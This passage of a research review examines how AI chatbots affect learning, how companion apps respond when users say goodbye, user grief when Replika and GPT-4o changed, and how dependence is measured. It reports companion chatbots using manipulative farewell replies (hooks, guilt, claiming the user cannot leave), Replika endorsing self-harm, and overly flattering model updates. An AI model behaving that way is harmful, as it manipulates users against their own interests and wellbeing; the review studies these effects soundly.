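Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why help might make people give up. People who have just had answers in seconds may come to think of three minutes on a fraction as a long time. Without struggling with a problem, they also don't find out that they could have solved it. The researchers expect the first effect to reinforce itself, because each request for help makes unaided work seem slower and the next request more tempting.

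Neither study shows that using an assistant makes people quicker to turn to it again. Liu and colleagues did not offer the assistant a second time, so they could not measure this. In Turkey, about two thirds of opening messages to GPT Base in the first session only repeated the question or asked for the answer, compared with 62% in the fourth. An experiment could test for the effect by letting all participants choose whether to use an assistant a week later, with a small charge for each answer.

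How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who never used it solved 89%, well above the group without AI. This suggests that more able or determined people asked for less help.

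*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, using data from a commercial maths platform for nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Students began to spend less time on practice problems written in text, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs, which are not. In supervised tests, they also did worse on the text problems relative to the graph ones. This is indirect evidence of chatbot use, but it is hard to think of another reason why only the easily pasted problems would be affected.

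### When AI help improved learning

A chatbot that will give answers does not always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly allowed or forbade the use of AI, and provided GPT-4o in its ordinary form. Students allowed to use it scored 6.7 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later.

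They spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. More than half asked AI to explain concepts. Those who mainly had it draft their essays produced better ones that day, but they had lost the advantage a week later, when they wrote without help. The kind of learning probably matters too, since a clear explanation can teach someone what gene editing is, but learning to solve equations takes practice.

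These students also judged the effect of AI on their scores fairly accurately. That may partly be luck, since students with and without access both expected AI to help, and here it did. But the groups that gained most also thought they had gained most, so they had some sense of what they had learned.

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford review of 52 causal studies, found that AI tends to help more when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work. Neither use helps consistently, and no study yet shows whether gains last. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), Deming counted 75 studies, of which 49 had broadly positive results, 16 had mixed or null results and 10 had negative results. The count gives a pilot with 20 students the same weight as a trial with 2,000, but it shows that the Turkish result is not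 typical of AI in education as a whole.

### Hints are not always better

Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 199 American college students received feedback from GPT-5. Some got the correct answer and an explanation at once, while others got encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answer immediately scored higher on the later test, although the hints made people feel more independent. An explained answer may teach a good deal to someone who has already tried the problem, whereas GPT Base users could ask before trying anything.

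Students can also ignore a tutor that won't give answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, which was set up to coach students, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Maths scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as with the same practice platform without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days. Other students may treat hints as a slow way of getting answers. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), a meta-analysis of tutoring software, describes this habit among students who are less able to regulate their own learning.

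Results are better when teachers organise how students use the tutor. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial in Sierra Leone in which teachers built Gemini's Guided Learning mode into half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Among 1,763 students, it raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations compared with ordinary lessons. Google makes the product, and the gain could be partly due to the new lesson format, in which students worked in pairs. By contrast, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) found that adding an AI tutor to courses at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations in comparisons between sections of the same course. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. Withholding answers is therefore a reasonable safeguard during practice, but students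 also need a reason to do the work.

### If the tool is always there

Tech & Learning raises the objection that tests without AI may no longer matter now that everyone has it. Few people regret that calculators have made them slow at long division. The objection holds when people need a skill only for its results, the results are easy to check, and no other skill builds on it. For example, the shopkeeper who wants 400 photographs renamed loses nothing by not learning to write the script.

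It fails for skills that people need in order to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who has not mastered fractions cannot learn algebra, even if a machine can do the fractions. An engineer who learned trigonometry twenty years ago and now leaves it to a chatbot gets slower at it, but a fifteen-year-old who leaves it to a chatbot may never understand the subjects that depend on it, or know what to ask for.

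It also fails where a person has to take over or judge the result. Bastani and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots limit their use of autopilot so they can still fly when it fails. They also argue that students need maths to catch a chatbot's errors. That argument was stronger when GPT-4 got half the problems wrong, but it still applies to work that depends on facts the chatbot doesn't have, such as whether a patient looks worse than the chart suggests.

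Persistence is a harder case, because people need it for things no chatbot can do for them, such as learning the violin or staying in a difficult conversation with a sister. If ten minutes of easy answers weakened persistence in general, always having a chatbot available would not make up for the loss. But Liu and colleagues tested people only on the kind of problem they had just been doing, so the effect may be limited to fractions and reading.

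Students can't judge whether relying on a chatbot is worthwhile unless they know how much it harms their learning, and the students in Turkey thought it did no harm. A teacher could show them the effect by setting one problem a week without the chatbot and letting them compare their scores with and without it.

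## When users try to leave, and when the chatbot changes

People who use a chatbot for company rarely go without it on purpose to find out what it does for them, but something close to that test happens when they say goodbye, and again when the company alters or withdraws the chatbot. Some companion apps answer a goodbye with messages that keep people talking, though not because people enjoy them. Some users grieved in public when Replika and ChatGPT changed, which is good evidence of attachment but much weaker evidence of dependence.

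### Answering a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot as they would to a person. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer ones. The share passed 50% among the longest conversations. The most involved users are therefore the most likely to say they are leaving, which gives an app a chance to stop them.

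To test how apps respond to a goodbye, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges, it sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The app tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, the wellbeing app, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

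Some of the manipulative replies were much worse than others. About a third suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might. In 13%, or about 5% of all goodbyes on the five apps, the chatbot told the user they could not go, for example by describing itself grabbing their arm. A few of these replies may have been in character, because the researchers picked popular characters at random on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, and someone who chooses a jealous vampire may want to be told to stay. Such replies are harder to excuse on Replika, which is presented as a caring companion.

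The audit can't show whether anyone designed these replies, since a model that has learned from romantic fiction might produce them unprompted. Flourish's result does suggest that a company can avoid them if it wants to. (De Freitas has a stake in Flourish, and two of the authors judged the replies, but a plea not to leave is fairly easy to recognise.)

In May 2025 the researchers tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 American adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either an ordinary farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined getting one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale from 0 to 100.

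| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness ("I exist solely for you") | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The fourteenfold increase the paper reports is in the number of messages people sent after the hook. The time they stayed rose about sixfold, or by 82 seconds. A hook that held Ruth that long every night would take up a little over eight hours of her time a year. It would probably stop working well before the year was over, once she learned that the "one more thing" was never worth hearing.

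In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, those who got the hook were more curious than those who got an ordinary farewell (about 68 against 51 out of 100), but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing (57 in both groups), so enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the hook clearly caused the added curiosity. It is very plausible that this curiosity then kept people talking, but that is an inference from a mediation analysis.

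With the other replies, anger was associated with more messages but not with more time, which is consistent with people typing a quick retort and leaving. Guilt explained neither the messages nor the time. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In three quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% the person replied politely. One participant whose chatbot had responded with neediness wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

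Staying on is therefore weak evidence of a bond. These people had known Jessie for fifteen minutes at most, and the hook kept them chatting just as long after five minutes as after fifteen. Asking what someone wanted to say is also ordinary politeness. Kirk and colleagues recorded people choosing to say goodbye when they could simply finish, and that choice probably has more to do with attachment.

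As the last column of the table shows, needy and coercive replies put people off, so companies have a reason to drop them. The hook did not put people off, even though they rated it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye. Competition between apps could therefore remove the crudest tactics but leave the hook, which is the most effective one.

### A chatbot with needs of its own

Guilt may matter more among people who have used a chatbot for longer. Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022), in *Too human and not human enough*, studied nearly 600 posts about mental health that Replika users wrote on Reddit between 2017 and 2021. Some users felt that Replika had its own needs and emotions, and that they had to attend to them. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* lists the features that the study linked to dependence, including a humanlike appearance, a relationship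 that seems mutual and Replika "expressing intense needs and demands".

This tie differs from the one most dependence questionnaires measure. Ruth might be able to spend a week at her sister's without the chatbot, but still cut the visit short because she didn't like to think of it waiting. She would score low on separation distress, yet not feel free to leave.

It also complicates the idea, from the trial at the University of British Columbia, that looking after someone relieves loneliness. Looking after Replika takes the same effort, but there is probably nobody at the other end to benefit, and Replika can't return the favour with practical help, such as with a house move.

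Many users also praised Replika in their posts for supporting them through existing mental health conditions and making them feel less alone, according to Scientific American. In one post, though, a user had asked whether to cut themselves with a razor, and Replika had said they should. The researchers chose posts about mental health from a forum for enthusiasts, so the study shows that this form of dependence exists but not how common it is. Replika ran on much simpler software in its early years than companions do now, so a model evidently doesn't need to be very capable to make someone feel responsible for it.

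### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) describe what followed in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Luka, the company behind the app, removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without telling them. Roughly half of Replika's users considered themselves to be in a romantic relationship with it. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Users wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let people who had joined before February go back to the old version.

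The researchers ran automated classifiers on 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February. Negative posts rose from 23 per day before the removal to 141 per day after it, and their share stayed high for most of the month. Negative posts did not rise similarly in the same weeks of 2022 or around another Replika update, so the removal was almost certainly the cause.

It is less clear why people were upset. Posts with mental health terms such as "I want to die" rose from 4 to 63, while posts with the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. Erotic role-play was a paid feature, and a lifetime subscription cost $300, so many users had reason to be angry whether or not they had lost a partner. Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had classed as sad, and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 tied it to the total loss of the person's Replika.

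A 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, also led by De Freitas, covers ChatGPT's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 as well. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports the results from 54,861 Reddit posts, written in the 30 days before and after each change:

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about a lost attachment that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

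The reaction was stronger on the Replika forums, as expected for an app sold as a companion. But the mix of people posting on a forum can change. In the earlier study, posts about Replika rose from 93 to 374 a day. Much of the increase in the negative share could have come from unhappy users posting more often and new ones joining to complain, while regular users felt much as before. The researchers also counted words such as "depressed" and "suicide" without assessing the people who wrote them, so posts offering help might have been counted along with posts asking for it.

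The pattern also appears beyond these two cases. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) cites an analysis of 30 disruptions to AI companions, which found that expressions of anxiety, stress and grief on Reddit rose immediately afterwards. Some of these reactions were worse when users got little support with the transition.

De Freitas and colleagues think people grieve because the companion no longer seems to be the same individual, and they tested this by asking users of companion apps to imagine an update. In one experiment with 320 users, expected mourning was 51 on a 100-point scale among those who imagined their companion had turned cold, compared with 8 among those whose companion had not changed. When users could restore the old version of a companion that had turned cold, the score fell to 39. In another experiment, with 302 users, even an improvement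 raised expected mourning. The score was 40 if the update let the companion talk to thousands more users and be in love with hundreds of them, and 14 if nothing changed. Unlike the forum studies, these experiments were randomised, but they measured what people think they would feel.

### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT is the largest case so far, and it involved a product that nobody had marketed as a companion. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, reconstructs the sequence, mostly from OpenAI's own announcements:

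- **13 May 2024:** OpenAI releases GPT-4o, which becomes the default model in ChatGPT.
- **April 2025:** OpenAI withdraws an update to it that had made its replies too flattering.
- **7 August 2025:** GPT-5 replaces it as the default, and most users lose access to GPT-4o. Within days, after protests, OpenAI brings it back as an option.
- **September 2025:** OpenAI begins to switch some sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even when the user has chosen GPT-4o.
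- **13 February 2026:** OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT, with about two weeks' notice.

OpenAI later acknowledged that some users had needed more time and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style. It had also listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, a claim that depends on how it measured this. If the company was right, removing GPT-4o would hurt the most dependent users most, but keeping it would give others time to become dependent too.

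*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) gives the best account of the first protest. It covers English posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Some users had named the chatbot and felt that it could not survive on another model. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. Another regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye. Others had lost a tool, and one creative professional called the sudden removal a huge blow to business.

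Lai and a second coder found signs of emotional attachment in 27% of the 1,482 posts and of practical dependence in 13%, with 6% showing both. Nearly 60% fitted none of their ten categories. Most of the posts did not express grief, although it is the most memorable part of the protest.

Many users objected above all to having no say. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were almost twice as likely as others to talk about users' rights (28% against 15%), but not significantly more likely to use the language of grief and friendship. Lai concludes that taking away the choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. The link is partly to be expected, because complaining about a lost choice is already close to talking about rights. Among posts with words like "forced", 52% talked about rights, but there were only 31 such posts. Still, the results show that people can protest for reasons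 other than losing a companion. Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts, which runs to March 2026, also contains both affection for GPT-4o and doubts about its replacement and how OpenAI made the decision. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes Japanese and English comments in which some people mourn a friend and others compare the two models' reasoning.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o's successors were really colder and concluded, as its title says, that empathy was not what changed. If that is right, users were reacting to a change of manner, or to change itself. OpenAI said it had carried GPT-4o's "warmth" over to newer models, but people with AI companions told Semafor (*Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal*) that the newer models did not communicate in the same way.

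Some users found ways to keep their companions. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes people who wrote instructions to restore a companion's behaviour or moved it to another company's service. Lai found few such accounts in August 2025, perhaps because people who believed their companion existed only in GPT-4o thought there was nothing to move.

### From grief to dependence

Emotional dependence involves both distress at separation and a sense of need, and grief is evidence only of the distress. A man whose best friend moves to Australia may be miserable for months even though he could always manage on his own.

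People also grieve for things nobody would call them dependent on. Some cry when their parents sell the family home. When Coca-Cola changed its recipe in 1985, loyal drinkers protested until the company brought the old one back. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, and the answers averaged 75 out of 100 for a pet, 64 for Replika and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika's score was closer to the pet's than to the brand's, which supports the idea that the bond is real. But since even a brand scored 47, part of Replika's 64 must reflect how people answer such questions. The users also expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika.

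Dependence can exist without grief, too. Suppose a neighbour of Ruth's talks to ChatGPT for six hours a day and has stopped answering the phone. When GPT-4o disappears, he tries GPT-5, dislikes it, and moves his six hours a day to Gemini that same evening. He doesn't grieve for GPT-4o, because any chatbot will do. Researchers who looked for dependent users only among people who grieved would miss him, and might include someone who had talked to "Rui" for twenty minutes a day and slept well.

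A woman whom Semafor calls Abbey considers herself married to her ChatGPT companion, Lucian, and is working with a human therapist to cut her time with him from 15 hours a day to eight. Her hours and her need for help in reducing them are better signs to look for, because they would point to problematic use even if OpenAI had never withdrawn anything.

The protesters are also a poor guide to other users. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, with an average of four posts each. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is roughly one user in a million. Many more may have been upset without posting, but the posts can't show how many. The protesters may have been sincere, but they were also campaigning to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI had restored it within days of the first protest, which gave them good reason to describe their loss as strongly as they could. Lai makes a similar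 point about posts written for an audience.

Reviews of the wider literature reach cautious conclusions. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026) found 14 studies relevant to the alteration or loss of AI companions. Their reports of anxiety, depression and withdrawal came largely from what users wrote online rather than from clinical diagnoses. Some users continued to grieve, while others regained a sense of control or turned back towards other people. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review found that people form meaningful bonds with them, but that the evidence does not establish a distinct behavioural addiction, or attachment in the strict sense psychologists use for bonds between people.

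The forum studies also lacked random assignment. Zhao and colleagues used it in a trial and found that a break from AI assistants had no significant effect on mood. Their participants were volunteers who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result doesn't contradict the grief people expressed on Reddit, but it is a reason not to assume that everyone who loses a chatbot suffers.

To find out how often grief comes with dependence, researchers would need to question a random sample of a chatbot's users before it changes. They would ask about the sense of need, failed attempts to cut down, sleep, work and time with friends, and repeat the questions a week, a month and six months after the change. A sample of 5,000 would be large enough to detect rare cases. If 1% of users were seriously affected, it would contain about 50 of them, and the estimate would have a margin of error of

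1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 5,000) ≈ 0.3 percentage points

Such a survey would still not separate the effects of losing the model from those of other events that month. A company could solve this by randomly assigning each user one of two retirement dates, four weeks apart. This would not take the model from anyone who would otherwise have kept it, and for those four weeks researchers could compare the people who had lost it with those who still had it. The comparison would show whether the people who had felt they needed the chatbot were the ones who stopped sleeping or missed work, or whether they found another chatbot, rang a friend and carried on. OpenAI's two weeks' notice in February 2026 would have left enough time for the first survey.

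## Do the measures capture dependence?

A survey of users before and after a model's retirement would be useful only if its questions measured dependence well. The same person can score as dependent on one existing questionnaire and not on another, and young adults who call themselves dependent mostly disagree with the statements meant to identify them. Researchers can study conversation logs without relying on self-reports, but the signs they find most easily there are among the least worrying.

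### Writing a questionnaire

In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) built a scale of dependence on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. They wrote 26 statements about feeling understood by a chatbot, bonding with it, getting more done with it and leaving decisions to it. In spring 2025, 526 British adults rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

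The researchers first checked that people with higher scores overall also tended to agree more with each statement, and dropped seven statements that failed. They then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Working with half the sample, they dropped seven more statements that fitted poorly or overlapped with others, and confirmed the result in the other half. Twelve statements remained, in two groups of six:

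- **Instrumental dependency**, such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy".
- **Relationship dependency**, such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion".

The usual check on such a group is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of statements (k) and their average correlation with one another (r):

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The six instrumental statements had an alpha of 0.84, which implies an average correlation of about 0.47 between them. The relationship statements had an alpha of 0.91. Both values are good, but they show only that answers to the statements in each group are correlated, not that the statements measure dependence.

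Studies in other languages have found the same division into two groups. *Development and validation of the German version of the large language model* reports it among 402 German speakers. In *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026) found it among 387 Turkish users after removing one statement.

The scale's omissions are harder to interpret. Yankouskaya and colleagues point out that several of the discarded statements resembled symptoms of internet addiction, such as losing control of one's time, and take this as a sign that dependence on LLMs is a different phenomenon. But loss of control may have dropped out because of awkward phrasing, even if many users experience it. All seven statements that failed the first check were reverse-worded, so disagreeing with them indicated dependence. One read, "I spend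 exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding." People often misread such statements, and the Turkish team later removed the only reverse-worded one that had survived.

### Scales borrowed from addiction research

Most other scales are based on ideas about addiction. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found scales adapted from research on social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale follows the criteria for gaming disorder. Fang and colleagues used 11 addiction-style statements in the ChatGPT trial, including "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success".

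Dagnino and colleagues object that these scales assume heavy AI use works like gambling or gaming, an assumption that research needs to test. Many scales also mix different things in one score. One study of learners combined difficulty in stopping, seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend and preferring it for finding information. Two students could get the same score, one because she can't stop and the other because he finds ChatGPT more useful than a search engine.

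Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. Some treat dependence and addiction as synonyms. But *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026), a survey of software engineers, uses "dependence" to mean making a tool part of everyday work, which is closer to ordinary reliance.

### Ruth's scores

Suppose Ruth has named her chatbot and thinks of it as a friend, but still sleeps well and sees her sister. On the 11 problematic-use statements, rated from 1 to 5, she gives a 4 for turning to the chatbot to relieve anxiety. She gives a 2 to three others, such as having it constantly on her mind, and a 1 to the remaining seven, which include lost sleep and hiding her use from her family. Her average is close to the minimum:

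(4 + 3 × 2 + 7 × 1) ÷ 11 ≈ 1.5

On the relationship half of LLM-D12, she strongly agrees that she shares her private life with the chatbot and that it makes her feel less alone (6 each). She agrees that it is like a genuine companion and that it reduces her need to talk to others (5 each), and gives a 3 for its adding to her social life. She strongly disagrees that it is only a tool. That answer is a 1, which the scoring reverses to 6:

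6 + 6 + 5 + 5 + 3 + (7 − 1) = 31 out of 36

The average in the British sample was about 14. On the instrumental half, Ruth scores 13, well below the average of 21, because she rarely asks the chatbot to help her decide anything.

Ruth's score on one scale therefore suggests that nothing is wrong, while her score on half of the other is far above average. Both results are reasonable. She has lost neither sleep nor control. The six relationship statements mostly describe attachment; one is about displacement, and none covers distress at being without the chatbot. Yankouskaya and colleagues themselves say that a high score need not mean anything has gone wrong, so calling it "dependency" is misleading.

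Ruth's neighbour, who stays up every night asking a chatbot about history, would get the opposite result, scoring high on problematic use and near the minimum on relationship dependency. His instrumental score might be unremarkable, since four of those six statements are about decisions.

### People who call themselves dependent

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* compared existing scales with people's own views of whether they were dependent. Between June and August 2025, 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly said whether they felt dependent on them. The 74 who said they did still mostly disagreed with the statements on the scales. Their median rating for feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without a chatbot was 2 out of 4, compared with 1 for the others. The median rating for being unable to bear losing access was 1 out of 5 in both groups.

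Part of the explanation is that these people meant something else by dependence. They described using chatbots constantly, for almost any purpose, and handing over their learning, decisions and emotions. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so a scale adapted from research on emotional dependence between people was unlikely to fit them. The researchers had also told participants that some people depend on glasses to see, so that they would not assume dependence was bad. Participants could then call themselves dependent without thinking they relied on chatbots too much, and the typical dependent participant disagreed that they did.

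The study did not include LLM-D12, whose instrumental statements might have matched better. One participant felt the need to consult a chatbot before making any decision, which is close to what those statements describe.

How often people used chatbots was a better guide to whether they felt dependent than how long they used them at a time:

| Measure of use | Correlation with feeling dependent | Dependent group (median) | Others (median) |
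|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.53 | Several times a day | Several times a week |
| Change over time | 0.35 | Increased a lot | Increased a little |
| Session length | 0.17 | Same as others | Same as dependent group |

This finding is useful because a person who checks every email with ChatGPT may never have a long session. But it is partly circular, since participants defined dependence as frequent use and probably judged their own dependence by how often they opened the app. Frequency also seems to indicate instrumental dependence better than relationship dependence. In *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), people who used LLMs several times a day had higher instrumental scores than those who used them less than daily, but their relationship scores did not differ.

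The young adults also rated how 15 design features affected their use. Only validation of their thoughts and feelings clearly separated the groups. The dependent participants typically said it somewhat increased their use, while the others reported no effect. The researchers counted a difference between groups only if it was large as well as statistically significant. Reminders to come back narrowly missed this threshold, with a correlation of 0.33 against 0.35 for validation, so the result does not show that other features are harmless. The validation finding fits the experiments on sycophancy, in which people preferred chatbots that agreed with them.

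### The dispute over "addiction"

The critical review that Dolan describes, published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, found that 12 studies had not established true attachment or a distinct addiction. The team, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, compared what was measured in the studies with the terms used for it. They counted someone as attached only if the person showed all four signs of a bond in attachment theory, including distress at separation. They counted use as problematic only if it involved loss of control, neglect of other priorities or real harm. Liking a chatbot or feeling supported by it is not enough to meet either definition.

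The review is a good reason not to diagnose people from a questionnaire. It is weaker evidence that addiction does not occur, because studies that never measured loss of control could not have detected addiction. The team also does not claim to have found every relevant study. Its records of the original search were lost, and the review stops at 2025.

The best reply to the critics is that some users do describe the conflict and relapse said to be missing, in accounts that Shen and colleagues collected on Reddit. The World Health Organization's criteria for gaming disorder do not require proof of a new brain mechanism, so requiring it for chatbots would be inconsistent. According to Neuroscience News, Shen and colleagues also blame deliberate design, such as messages that make users feel guilty for deleting their accounts.

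Teenagers give similar accounts. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) analysed 318 posts about Character.AI. The most common theme was wanting to continue while feeling bad about excessive use. In 16 posts, teenagers described giving up hobbies, and in 15 they described quitting and then going back.

On attachment, Harvard D3 cites a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Such closeness is more than casual liking, but it does not establish all four parts of the definition.

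The Reddit accounts are strong evidence that some people have lost control of their chatbot use, but it is less clear whether this is a distinct addiction. Some of the six components are weak evidence of addiction on their own. A keen chess player thinks about chess all day (salience), plays to cheer up (mood modification) and plays more each year (tolerance). Conflict and relapse are more serious, but a clinician would also need to know whether depression or social anxiety came first and explains the other symptoms. Yankouskaya and colleagues worry that applying clinical criteria too freely will label sensible habits as symptoms. The term "problematic use" describes the serious cases and leaves open whether they are a separate disorder.

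### Finding dependence in conversations

In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published a taxonomy for identifying overreliance from what people write to companion chatbots. They list 14 behaviours to look for, such as treating the AI as irreplaceable compared with people, but do not say how much emotional support is too much.

Four of the taxonomy's 14 labels are also used for statements in the LLM-D12 questionnaire, including sharing one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. The taxonomy therefore shares some of the questionnaire's ambiguity between attachment and dependence. It also defines emotional dependence broadly enough to include saying that the chatbot brought relief.

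Between three and five people coded each conversation independently. To measure how well they agreed, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which is unrelated to Cronbach's:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The median for the overreliance behaviours was 0.73, which is respectable for such subtle judgements. The lowest was 0.53, for compulsively returning to the chatbot.

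At least one of the behaviours appeared in 9.8% of users' messages, though most instances were mild. Users treated the AI as a companion in 58 of the 72 conversations with any sign of overreliance, but expressed distress about losing it or seeing it change in only two. Compulsive return appeared once in the whole collection. The behaviours closest to dependence and problematic use were among the rarest. They may be rare in life too, or people who can't stop using a chatbot may seldom mention it to the chatbot.

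Nguyen and colleagues coded harms separately from behaviours, but their list of harms includes "dependency". Some of the overlap they found between emotional dependence and harm therefore follows from how they defined harm.

They also tested whether three open models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the behaviours automatically. They scored them with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases found):

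F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up met the researchers' standard. No set-up found any cases of the other two, compulsive return and feeling less need to talk to other people.

Even the successful detectors would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. The best one for emotional dependence had an F1 of 0.78 on test sets in which one message in five was a real case. In the full collection, only 178 of 12,726 messages were. Suppose that precision and recall in the test were both 0.78. The detector would then have wrongly flagged about 5.5% of the other messages. At that rate, the full collection would produce:

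- correct flags: 178 × 0.78 ≈ 139
- false alarms: 12,548 × 0.055 ≈ 690

Only about one flag in six would be correct. The share should be higher in real use, because the researchers deliberately included difficult negative examples in the tests, but they warn against using the test results to estimate precision there. A company that interrupted users after every flag would still bother many people who were fine.

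A model's prompt can also build in a disputed definition of dependence. *Frictionless Love* (2026) uses a model to look for signs of addiction in accounts of companion chatbots, and its prompt lists "Dependency (Attachment to Chatbot)" as one sign. A model that follows this prompt could count affection as a symptom of addiction.

### What the developers count

OpenAI looks for signs that someone is attached to ChatGPT at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users (150,000 per 100 million) and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment.

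OpenAI also tests how its models respond to such users. An automated grader judged that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, compared with 50% for the previous version. The company has since reported scores for emotional reliance in system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models. Clinicians who rated replies to sensitive conversations agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, so experts can disagree about whether a reply meets the standard. The 97% also measures ChatGPT's replies rather than their effect on users. Ruth's chatbot could score well for suggesting every evening that she ring her sister, even if she never did.

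*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's 2026 study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, covers a different risk, disempowerment. It defines this as a chatbot leading someone towards distorted beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 had severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers rated attachment and dependence separately, as factors that make disempowerment more likely. They found severe attachment in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe dependence in about one in 2,500. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so user approval is a poor safeguard against it.

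These rates are far below the 63% of conversations in which Nguyen and colleagues found some sign of overreliance, but the findings do not conflict. Nguyen and colleagues counted any of 14 behaviours, however mild, in chat histories from companion apps, while Anthropic's figures cover only severe cases in conversations with a general-purpose assistant. A single conversation also cannot show whether someone has returned to the chatbot every night for a year.

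### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | A sense of need, distress, failed attempts to cut down | Habits people do not notice or admit, and anything the chosen scale leaves out |
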